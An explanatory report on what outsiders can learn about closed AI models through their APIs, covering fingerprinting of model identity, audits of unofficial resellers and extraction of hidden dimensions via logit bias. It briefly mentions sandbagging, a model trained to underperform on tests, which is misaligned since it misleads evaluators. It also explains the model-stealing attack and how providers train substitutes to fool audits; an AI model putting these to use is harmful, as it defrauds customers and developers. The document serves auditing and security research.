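# Inferring a Rival AI System's Capabilities from Interaction Alone

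## What can an outsider observe of a closed AI model?

Companies and governments often want to know what a competitor's AI model can do, but usually they can study it only as a customer can, by sending it requests and reading the replies. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internal workings and change it.

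Developers differ in how much of a model they release. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture at the University of Southern California, Finlayson (2026) distinguishes fully open models such as OLMo, which come with their weights, training data and training code, from open-weight models such as Llama, whose developers publish only the weights. Users of closed models such as Claude and Gemini can only send text and receive text back. Finlayson gives four motives for closing a model, which are money, legal liability, protection against attacks that need the weights, and safety.

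Outside software reaches a closed model through an API, the interface that accepts requests and returns replies. The developer also publishes some facts about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the company's most capable model, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, and a limit of 128,000 tokens on each reply. A token is a word or part of a word. Most commercial providers release no details of their models' internal design, as Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

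### From request to reply

The service splits the text of a request into tokens and passes them through the model's stack of layers, which turn each position in the text into a list of *d* numbers. Engineers call *d* the hidden dimension and the number of layers the depth. The model then multiplies the list at the last position, *h*, by a large table of weights, *W*, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. The result, *z* = *Wh*, contains one raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

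The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here p_i is the probability of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, a setting that some APIs let the customer choose. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 2, they would be closer together, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The service draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the reply ends or reaches a limit.

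The same request can bring different replies because the model draws each token at random, and an outsider sees only the token drawn at each position, not the alternatives. If a token has a probability of 0.67, a tester working from text alone has to estimate that value by repeating the request and counting how often the token appears. A hundred repetitions still leave a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Some APIs report log probabilities, the natural logarithms of these values (about −0.4 for a probability of 0.67), and then a single request is enough.

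Many current models also generate long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI hides this text but reports its length and charges for it. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a 75-token request produces 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but sees only the 162-token answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the original, and the company's recent models return no reasoning text by default. They do return an encrypted copy, which the customer's software can send back with the next request but cannot read. An outsider can therefore often tell how much reasoning went into an answer without seeing the reasoning itself.

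Separate filter programs, usually classifiers, may interrupt a reply when they detect requests or outputs the developer does not want to serve. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can stop a request before any output or partway through a reply. The customer then receives an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy area such as cyber harm or biological harm. One area covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, so a rival's questions may trigger it. Customers can also arrange for another Claude model to take over a refused request. The reply names the model that produced it, and for about an hour afterwards the service may send the rest of that conversation straight to the substitute. A tester who does not check the model name could credit one model with another's answers.

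A reply includes information about how it was produced, as well as text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes replies that ended naturally from those that reached a token limit, paused to call an outside tool or ended in a refusal. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists fields for text, log probabilities, refusals and encrypted reasoning, although not every model fills them all. Customers can also measure response time themselves.

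| Stage | What an outsider may see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request and its token count | Any instructions the developer adds |
| Scoring | Log probabilities, on some models | Weights, internal activity, most of the scores |
| Reasoning | Token count, sometimes a summary | The reasoning itself |
| Filtering | A refusal, sometimes with its policy area | The classifiers and their thresholds |
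| Delivery | Text, stop reason, response time, price | Hardware, the developer's costs, other customers' load |

Time and price are the hardest of these to interpret. A slow answer may come from a large model, long hidden reasoning, a busy server or a filter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that generation with GPT-5.6 models can pause for several seconds while classifiers review the output. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra in faster modes, so one model has several speeds. Price is public and exact. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But outsiders do not know the profit margin or subsidy included in a price.

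### The ladder of access

What a tester can learn depends heavily on how much access the developer gives, which can be roughly ranked. The lowest level is text, with any accompanying counts and timings. The next level adds log probabilities, which let the tester read probabilities directly instead of estimating them by repeated sampling.

Fine-tuning, which comes above them, is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A developer can offer this through an API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer queries that copy without holding its weights. Fine-tuning matters for judging ability because it can bring out behaviour that prompting does not. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it gives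 a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

The highest level of access is to the weights, which lets a tester read the model's internal activity as it works, intervene in it, and retrain the model towards any goal. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but only the developer and those it invites can do it with a closed one.

Rivals are losing the intermediate levels of access to closed models, such as log probabilities and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log probability and temperature settings from any request that uses reasoning. Customers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they still can on some of the company's smaller models. Google has made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the absence was a bug, and the reply was that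 it was intended and that models in the 3.X series no longer return log probabilities. OpenAI also closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. A newcomer that wants to study GPT-6 Astra through the public API therefore has only the most basic level of access.

Researchers usually describe levels of access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they do not agree on what the labels cover. Black-box access generally means sending inputs and observing outputs, with no view of weights or internal activity, and white-box access means being able to inspect both. Definitions of the levels in between vary. Charnock and colleagues class log probabilities and fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Ellis and colleagues treat an API that reports one log probability per token as a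 restricted form of black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses grey-box access to mean holding the records of a deployment, such as logs, system prompts and traces of tool use, as a business running someone else's model might. This definition does not involve the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, to things like source code, training data and the developer's own test results. A claim that someone tested a model with grey-box access therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester had access to.

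Black-box access varies with who has it. An evaluator working with the developer before release may get a version without trained refusals, with the filters switched off and the raw reasoning visible. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access. A rival gets the commercial service, where, they point out, safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities and rate limits may keep a test too small to give a statistically meaningful result.

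### Four things to infer

Outsiders studying a closed model may want to know which model is answering, how it is built, what it can do, or what else the developer has that they cannot query.

Customers care most about a model's identity, because they pay for a particular model and have to take the seller's word that they are getting it. Finlayson cites Reflection 70B, which its creator announced on September 5, 2024 as the best open model in the world. Three days later, a user alleged that the API behind it was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that its operators were filtering the word "claude" out of its replies. Investigators who come across an unknown AI service also need to know which model is behind it, but they have no seller to ask.

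A competitor is more likely to ask how the model is built. Ellis and colleagues note that hidden dimension, depth and the total number of weights together determine how much memory a model needs and what it costs to run. These figures also affect its ability. A company that knew them could judge whether a rival's low price reflects a more efficient design or a willingness to lose money. The competitor will also want to know what the model can do, since that determines whether customers leave.

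A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons mainly needs to know what a model can do in those fields, and only secondarily how the model is designed. The government also has reason to ask about unreleased models, since these may be stronger than anything on sale. Unreleased models would matter even more to inspectors under an international agreement on AI, who might have to establish that a forbidden system does not exist.

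Answering one of these questions sometimes answers others. If a tester can show that an unidentified service runs a known open-weight model, anyone can download that model, examine its design and test it as much as they like. Test scores are weaker evidence of a model's design, because two models built quite differently may get the same score. A released model also provides no direct evidence of what its developer has not yet released.

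### Capability, willingness and the product

A model may fail a request because it lacks either the capability or the willingness. Capability means what a model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and not holding back. Willingness is shorthand for which of those things the model's training and the developer's rules allow it to do for a given user. If a model could write working attack software but refuses, a tester who marks the refusal as a wrong answer will underestimate the model's capability.

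The same model can be more willing to help some customers than others. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 offers the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but only to organisations that the company has verified. Similarly, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists three access programs for cybersecurity, "standard", "daybreak_blue" and "daybreak_red", and a customer's access to them depends partly on its organisation. A rival with an ordinary account may therefore see less of a model's ability in restricted fields than an approved customer does, and the gap could be large for the most dangerous skills.

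Labelled refusals help somewhat, because the tester learns that a filter caused the refusal and can set the question aside. But they do not show what the model would have answered or prove that the request was dangerous, since Anthropic says that harmless work can trigger its filters too. Access to raw reasoning would help more. Charnock and colleagues note that it can separate a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit, but commercial services withhold it. The hardest case is a model that gives a poor answer without refusing, perhaps because someone trained it to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

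An outsider also needs to distinguish a model from the product around it. Anthropic's Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user did not write. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, so two people who test "Claude", one in the app and one through the API, may be testing different things. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and leaves the others unpublished.

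Even through the API, a model's name does not fully specify the system that produces an answer. For instance, gpt-5.6 is an alias that sends requests to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. The customer can choose how much reasoning that model does, and can turn on a "pro" mode in which it does more work before returning a single answer. In another mode, one instance of the model directs several others in parallel and combines their results. A high score may therefore depend as much on the extra computation and how the developer organised it as on the weights.

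Whether an outsider should measure the product or the bare model depends on the purpose. A company competing for customers has to beat the product with its tools, settings and filters in place. A government that fears theft of the weights has to consider the bare model, because a thief could run it without the developer's filters and train the refusals away.

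## Which model is answering?

A tester could ask a service which model it is running, but the answers are unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could correctly name themselves. For instance, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family answered with DeepMind's name. These errors usually occur because developers train models on text that other models wrote, which contains the wrong name. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

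Fingerprinting relies on patterns in a model's replies. Naming an unknown model requires a form of fingerprinting called classification, which compares the replies with those of known models and picks the closest match. A customer who only wants to check a seller's claim can use another form, two-sample testing, which checks whether the service and a single reference model produce the same distribution of text.

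### Matching replies to a library

Pasquini and colleagues began by choosing their questions. A useful question draws different replies from different models, and similar replies from the same model when its settings change. Those settings include the temperature, the system prompt and any documents or reasoning instructions that an application adds. If M_v(q) is the reply of model *v* to question *q*, *s* and *s′* are two settings, and *d* measures the distance between two replies, then a good question makes

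E[d(M_v(q), M_v′(q))] large and E[d(s(M_v(q)), s′(M_v(q)))] small,

where E denotes an average over pairs of models in the first case and pairs of settings in the second.

They collected about 50 candidate prompts, including questions about the model's maker, ethical questions, mixtures of languages, and requests that models normally refuse. Refusals help because their wording varies from model to model. Even a false answer can help distinguish models. Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium names its family correctly. They then used a simple search to choose the eight prompts that worked best together.

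To build the library, Pasquini and colleagues ran 42 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, in simulated applications with 60 system prompts and a range of temperatures. They used existing software to turn each question and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network, with about 8 million weights, to predict the model from all eight exchanges. To identify the model behind an unknown service, a tester sends the service the eight questions and gives the replies to the network. The network identified the right version more than 95% of the time.

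This version of LLMmap can only output one of 42 model names, so it will misidentify any model outside its library. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained another version that produces a signature of 384 numbers, which is similar for replies from the same model and very different for replies from different models. The tester looks for the nearest signature in a database, and can add new models without retraining the network. If every stored signature is far away, the model may be one that nobody has catalogued.

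### Comparing two samples of text

Suppose a company sells access to Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, and a customer suspects that the company is running something cheaper. The company might have replaced the model or quantized it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) shows how the customer could check, using Meta's published weights as the reference.

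The customer sends the same prompts to the reference and to the service and collects *N* replies from each. If the two are the same model, a reply from one should resemble a reply from the other as closely as two replies from a single source resemble each other. Gao and colleagues measured resemblance by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. For two prompt-and-reply pairs *z* = (*x*, *y*) and *z′* = (*x′*, *y′*), this is

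k(z, z′) = 1[x = x′] · Σ_i 1[y_i = y′_i]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The test statistic estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (1 / N(N − 1)) · [Σ k(z, z′) within D_P + Σ k(z, z′) within D_Q] − (2 / N²) · Σ k(z, z′) between D_P and D_Q

Here D_P is the sample from the reference and D_Q is the sample from the service. The sums within a sample leave out comparisons of a reply with itself. For a single prompt, if two reference replies agree at 2.0 positions on average, two service replies at 2.4, and a reference reply and a service reply at 1.8, the statistic is 2.0 + 2.4 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.8. For identical models it would be close to zero.

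Random sampling also moves the statistic away from zero, so the customer needs to know how large it could get by chance. The customer can estimate this by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference and computing the statistic each time. If the observed value exceeds 95% of these simulated values, the customer concludes that the service differs from the reference, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

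Gao and colleagues first tried the test on alterations they had made themselves, such as quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). With about ten replies per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. Complete swaps were easier to detect. The test caught every swap they tried except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

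Gao and colleagues then bought replies from nine companies that were selling four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as sold by one company. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, even though a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version was accepted. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

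The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause. Quantization, a watermark, a hidden prompt or a mistake in the sampling code could produce the same result, and the altered model isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy scores.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for a dishonest provider to notice. A provider that notices an audit can send the suspicious requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Repeated prompts can reveal an audit, so the test sends each prompt to the service only once. It also uses prompts from real conversations.

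The tester gets *m* replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the reference model and gives every reply a score. For each token in a reply, the reference model ranks all the tokens that could have come at that point, from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appeared, so a reply made up entirely of the reference model's favourite tokens scores zero. The service's reply to prompt *i*, with score s_i, then gets a position among the reference replies:

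r_i = (number of reference scores below s_i + U_i × number equal to s_i) / m

U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's reply scores higher than 30 of 100 reference replies, with no ties, its position is 0.30. When the service runs the same model, the positions from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a substitute tends to bunch them together. A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures the departure from an even spread. With the *n* positions in increasing order, r_(1) to r_(n), it is

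ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues detected substitutions more often with this test than with the MMD test. It was also less sensitive to formatting. One provider's software dropped a leading space from every reply, and that alone made the MMD test report a difference every time. But the auditor must run the reference model to rank its tokens, which limits the method to open-weight models. The MMD test needs only text, so an auditor can use a developer's official API as the reference when checking a reseller of a closed model.

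### What auditors found among unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of fingerprinting to "shadow APIs". These unofficial services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them, and do not document where they send requests. To find them, Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers from two 2024 research conferences. Of the 92 projects that called language-model APIs, 21 used a shadow API. By following these services' web addresses into other projects, they found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 papers.

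They audited three of the more popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each. Using LLMmap with an updated library, they found that 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the right model, but at a much greater distance than the official API did. In most comparisons using the MMD test, the services' replies also differed from the official ones.

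To check these results, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of honest cases. The MMD test was right 88.33% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so false alarms do not explain the 11 failures. But the six endpoints covered only three advertised models, and real resellers may change prompts and settings in ways this check did not cover.

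The individual matches are less convincing than the total. LLMmap matched only four of the 11 failures to another developer's model, and the other seven to a relative of the advertised one. Two of those seven matches were to a more expensive model than the customer had ordered (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make either substitution.

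In the most striking mismatch, LLMmap identified the GPT-5 endpoints of two services as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights. Yet these endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done much worse. The endpoints' distances to GLM-4-9B were also large, at 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 between the official GPT-5 and its own library entry. GLM-4-9B may have been only the nearest entry to a model the library did not contain. The audit gives good reason to think that the two endpoints did not behave like the official GPT-5, but much weaker evidence about what they were running.

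### False alarms and missed changes

An honest reseller may add a system prompt or change the temperature while still supplying the advertised model. These changes alter the distribution of text, so a two-sample test can correctly detect a difference, but that difference doesn't prove that the reseller has swapped the model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and added documents. In 30 trials with an honest endpoint, the MMD test raised 29 false alarms and LLMmap raised 19. LLMmap also missed 14 of 60 real substitutions. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that added system prompts caused false alarms in 67% of cases with the MMD test and 53% with the rank-based test.

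Realistic system prompts also make it harder to identify an unknown model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap on services with 18 different system prompts, using a library of 27 models recorded under one general prompt. LLMmap ranked the right model first only 36.6% of the time. The figure rose to 57.4% when the library covered many system prompts and the number of candidates fell to 12. All three studies introduce a competing method, so the researchers had an interest in making the older ones look worse. Still, the studies used different models and prompts and found the same weakness.

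Their alternatives test behaviour that a system prompt is less likely to change. Fang and colleagues ask about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to repeat a particular answer, right or wrong, that other models seldom give. (Shared wrong answers can also suggest that two models have a common ancestor.) The tester records the official model's answers, measures how often they differ from one another, and checks whether the service's answers differ from them significantly more often. In the trials that had produced so many false alarms, this method produced none and caught all 60 substitutions. Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as rival calendar programs, and record which it chooses. This method had a false alarm rate of 7% with added system prompts.

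Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the official model. Six of the seven were sold as versions of Claude. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from the official model's on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% when the official model answered the questions again. Once the tester has recorded the reference answers, a check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

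Fingerprints can also fail to detect a change, especially light quantization. Zhu and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two open-weight models. Their rank-based test had an average power of 0.049 across different mixtures of genuine and substituted replies, about the same as raising alarms at random 5% of the time. When Gao and colleagues' test compared replies character by character, it detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time. It detected a 4-bit version every time. Classifiers do no better, according to Zhu and colleagues, who cite a finding in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) that fingerprinting fails to detect quantized substitutes.

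Failing to detect a lightly quantized copy may not matter much to someone assessing capabilities, since a copy that writes nearly identical text probably has similar abilities. But assuming this for every task would be risky. Gao and colleagues found more discrepancies with programming and general instruction prompts than with requests to continue a Wikipedia passage, perhaps because programming and following instructions are more sensitive to quantization.

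### Token counts

APIs often report how many tokens a request contained, and comparing these counts is easier than analysing text. Two models that split text the same way should give the same counts, apart from a fixed difference due to hidden instructions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether matching counts could show that two models belong to the same family.

Chen sent 30 texts, including English, Chinese, computer code and emoji, to pairs of models. For each text *i*, d_i is the second model's count minus the first's. If *m* is the most common difference across the texts, the score for the pair is

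s = (number of texts with d_i = m) / (number of texts with valid counts)

If one model reports exactly seven more tokens than the other on 27 of the 30 texts, and the remaining differences vary, the score is 0.9. Among 12 pairs Chen used to develop the method, every pair from the same family scored at least 0.7889 and every unrelated pair scored 0.5333 or less. Chen fixed the dividing line at 0.725 before testing 12 new pairs.

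The method did much worse on the new pairs. Rate limits, account restrictions and missing counts left only six of the 12 with enough data (50% coverage). Four of those six were same-family pairs, and the method recognised two of them, a sensitivity of 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%. The method correctly separated both unrelated pairs.

One pair it missed was the dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.4333, lower than some unrelated pairs had scored during development. The undated versions had scored 0.7889. Chen could not tell whether the cause was how the models split text, the hidden instructions around the request or the route the request took. A low score therefore does not show that two models come from different families, although a high score is good evidence that two services process text in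 the same way.

### Deliberate imitation

A provider can also try to defeat the tests. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, showed that further training can make a cheap model pass common fingerprinting tests as a more expensive one while remaining useful for ordinary requests. Under their mathematical assumptions, a cheaply adapted weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one on every possible input. But an auditor can ask only a limited number of questions, and the imitation needs to succeed only on the kinds of questions auditors ask. Passing a fingerprinting test is therefore weak evidence when the provider has an incentive to cheat. Hardware that certifies which model is running could avoid this problem, because the auditor would not have to judge from the text.

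### The Hunter Alpha case

In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha attracted wide attention. Many users thought it was DeepSeek V4, then unreleased, but one tester argued from its token behaviour that it was not. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, later said the model was its own. The episode is a useful natural experiment because people guessed the model's identity before its developer revealed it.

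The popular guess had little evidence behind it. Nobody outside DeepSeek had a copy of V4 to compare, so users could at most have noticed a resemblance to older DeepSeek models. Style and self-description are poor evidence of who made a model, since a model can pick up both by training on another model's output. People were also expecting a release from DeepSeek, which made it an obvious candidate regardless of the replies.

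The token argument led to the right conclusion, but it could not have proved it. If the tester was comparing how Hunter Alpha and older DeepSeek models split text, Chen's later results give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a mismatch was. In the new pairs, half of the related models and all of the unrelated ones scored low. At those rates, a mismatch should have lowered a 50% probability that Hunter Alpha was from DeepSeek to about 33%. Six pairs are too few to make that calculation precise, and DeepSeek could have changed how its models split text from one generation to the next. A close match with one of Xiaomi's earlier models would have been much stronger evidence than a mismatch with DeepSeek's.

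A classifier might not have helped either. It could have pointed to Xiaomi only if its library included a similar Xiaomi model, and perhaps not even then. When Li and colleagues tested their method on 12 models, they identified Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 least often, because its unusually long replies distorted their measure of similarity.

Xiaomi's claim to have built Hunter Alpha was the best evidence, since a developer knows what it has built and the real owner could have contradicted a false claim. Anyone who had saved enough of Hunter Alpha's replies could also check the claim with a two-sample test against a model that Xiaomi serves under its own name. But a difference might only mean that Xiaomi had updated the model since.

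### From identity to capability

Identifying a model helps a tester judge its capability if someone has already studied that model or can study it later, as with any open-weight model. For a closed model, there may be published test results, or the tester may have already run its own tests through the official API. In both cases, the evidence of capability comes from those studies, and the fingerprint only shows that they apply to the model being tested.

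Without such work, people can learn very little from a model's name. Knowing that Hunter Alpha came from Xiaomi did not help anyone judge how well it could write software. When a competitor releases a new model under its own name, the model's identity is rarely in doubt, but nobody outside the company has tested it yet. Fingerprinting is more useful for studying a reseller, an anonymous service or a product whose maker hides which model it uses.

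Even if a fingerprint correctly identifies a well-studied model, someone who relies on results from the developer's API can overestimate what another service can do. All three shadow APIs appeared to serve the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was 83.82% through Google's API and only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money, which could leave its style intact.

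Similar scores also don't show that two models are the same. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested that model separately on a set of difficult science questions, it scored 42.93%, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On competition mathematics, it scored only 3.33%, against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini.

Identifying only a model's family is even less informative. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family write more alike than models of the same size from different families. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights were close together by their measure. A tester who knew only that a service was running some version of Llama would not know whether it was one of the weakest or one of the strongest.

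## Can a model's architecture be inferred from probabilities and response times?

Fingerprinting reveals little about a new model from a known developer, but log probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, as two groups of researchers showed in 2024. Later work also used response times to estimate depth and the total number of weights.

### Why scores reveal the hidden dimension

A model computes its scores as *z* = *Wh*, where the table *W* is fixed and only *h* changes with the prompt. The length of *h* is the hidden dimension, *d*, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. It computes 128,256 scores from only 4,096 numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

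Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a prompt produces *h* = (a, b), the scores are a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | *h* (hidden) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
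| 3 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the first row minus the second. Any further prompt would also produce some combination of the first two rows, so the outsider can conclude that *d* is 2 without seeing *W* or *h*.

The same argument works at any size. Scores from *n* prompts form a matrix *Z* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the *n* hidden lists. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows, or columns, of which none is a combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and *W* has only *d* columns, so

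rank(Z) ≤ min(rank W, rank H) ≤ d

As the tester adds varied prompts, the rank rises until it reaches *d* and then stops.

Log probabilities work almost as well as raw scores. The log probability of token *i* is z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The second term is the same for every token in a row, so subtracting the row's average removes it. In the first row of the example, both the scores and the log probabilities become (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75).

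Computers round their results, so no row is an exact combination of others. Testers instead calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop after the first *d*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tried this on six open-weight models. Five estimates were within one of the true hidden dimension. The sixth was 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and the paper found that the model was using only 757 of its dimensions.

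### What the method recovered from commercial models

Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's reported the log probabilities of the five most probable tokens, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that adds a number of the customer's choice to a token's score before the softmax. Customers use this to discourage or favour particular words. It also let a tester bring any token into the top five. If the tester adds a bias *B* to token *i*, and *R* is the token that was most probable without the bias, then

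z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where y_i and y_R are the reported log probabilities. With a bias of 20 and reported values of −0.02 for the token and −4.00 for the reference, the token's original score was 16.02 below the reference's. Each request could cover four tokens, so 25,000 requests would recover a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finding the hidden dimension takes fewer, because the tester needs only slightly more than *d* tokens from each list.

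With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied the method to five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

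OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The confirmation makes the result unusually strong, since outsiders can seldom check an inference about a closed model against the developer's records.

The method recovers *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*, because replacing *W* with *WG* and *h* with *G*⁻¹*h* leaves every score unchanged. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because the operations between layers are not linear.

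At about the same time, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) studied a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted lists would explain the excess. Their guess is plausible, but OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

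They also estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about that many. The total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. Two more recent models, Llama 3.2 1B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the first has 1.24 billion weights and the second has 30.5 billion. Even an exact measurement of the hidden dimension can therefore leave a 25-fold uncertainty about size, and size is itself a poor guide to ability.

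The method can also be used for auditing. The lists a model can produce form a pattern that depends on *W*, and Finlayson and colleagues found that even successive versions of one small model, saved during training, had different patterns. If a service's scores change but still fit the old pattern, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the scores no longer fit, the provider has changed *W* too. The researchers suggested that providers might choose to keep the access that made the method possible, because it allows this kind of auditing.

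### How providers responded

Google and OpenAI limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log probabilities. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and his co-authors explain that they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. A user on OpenAI's forum noticed the effect and reported in *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method did not work on its models.

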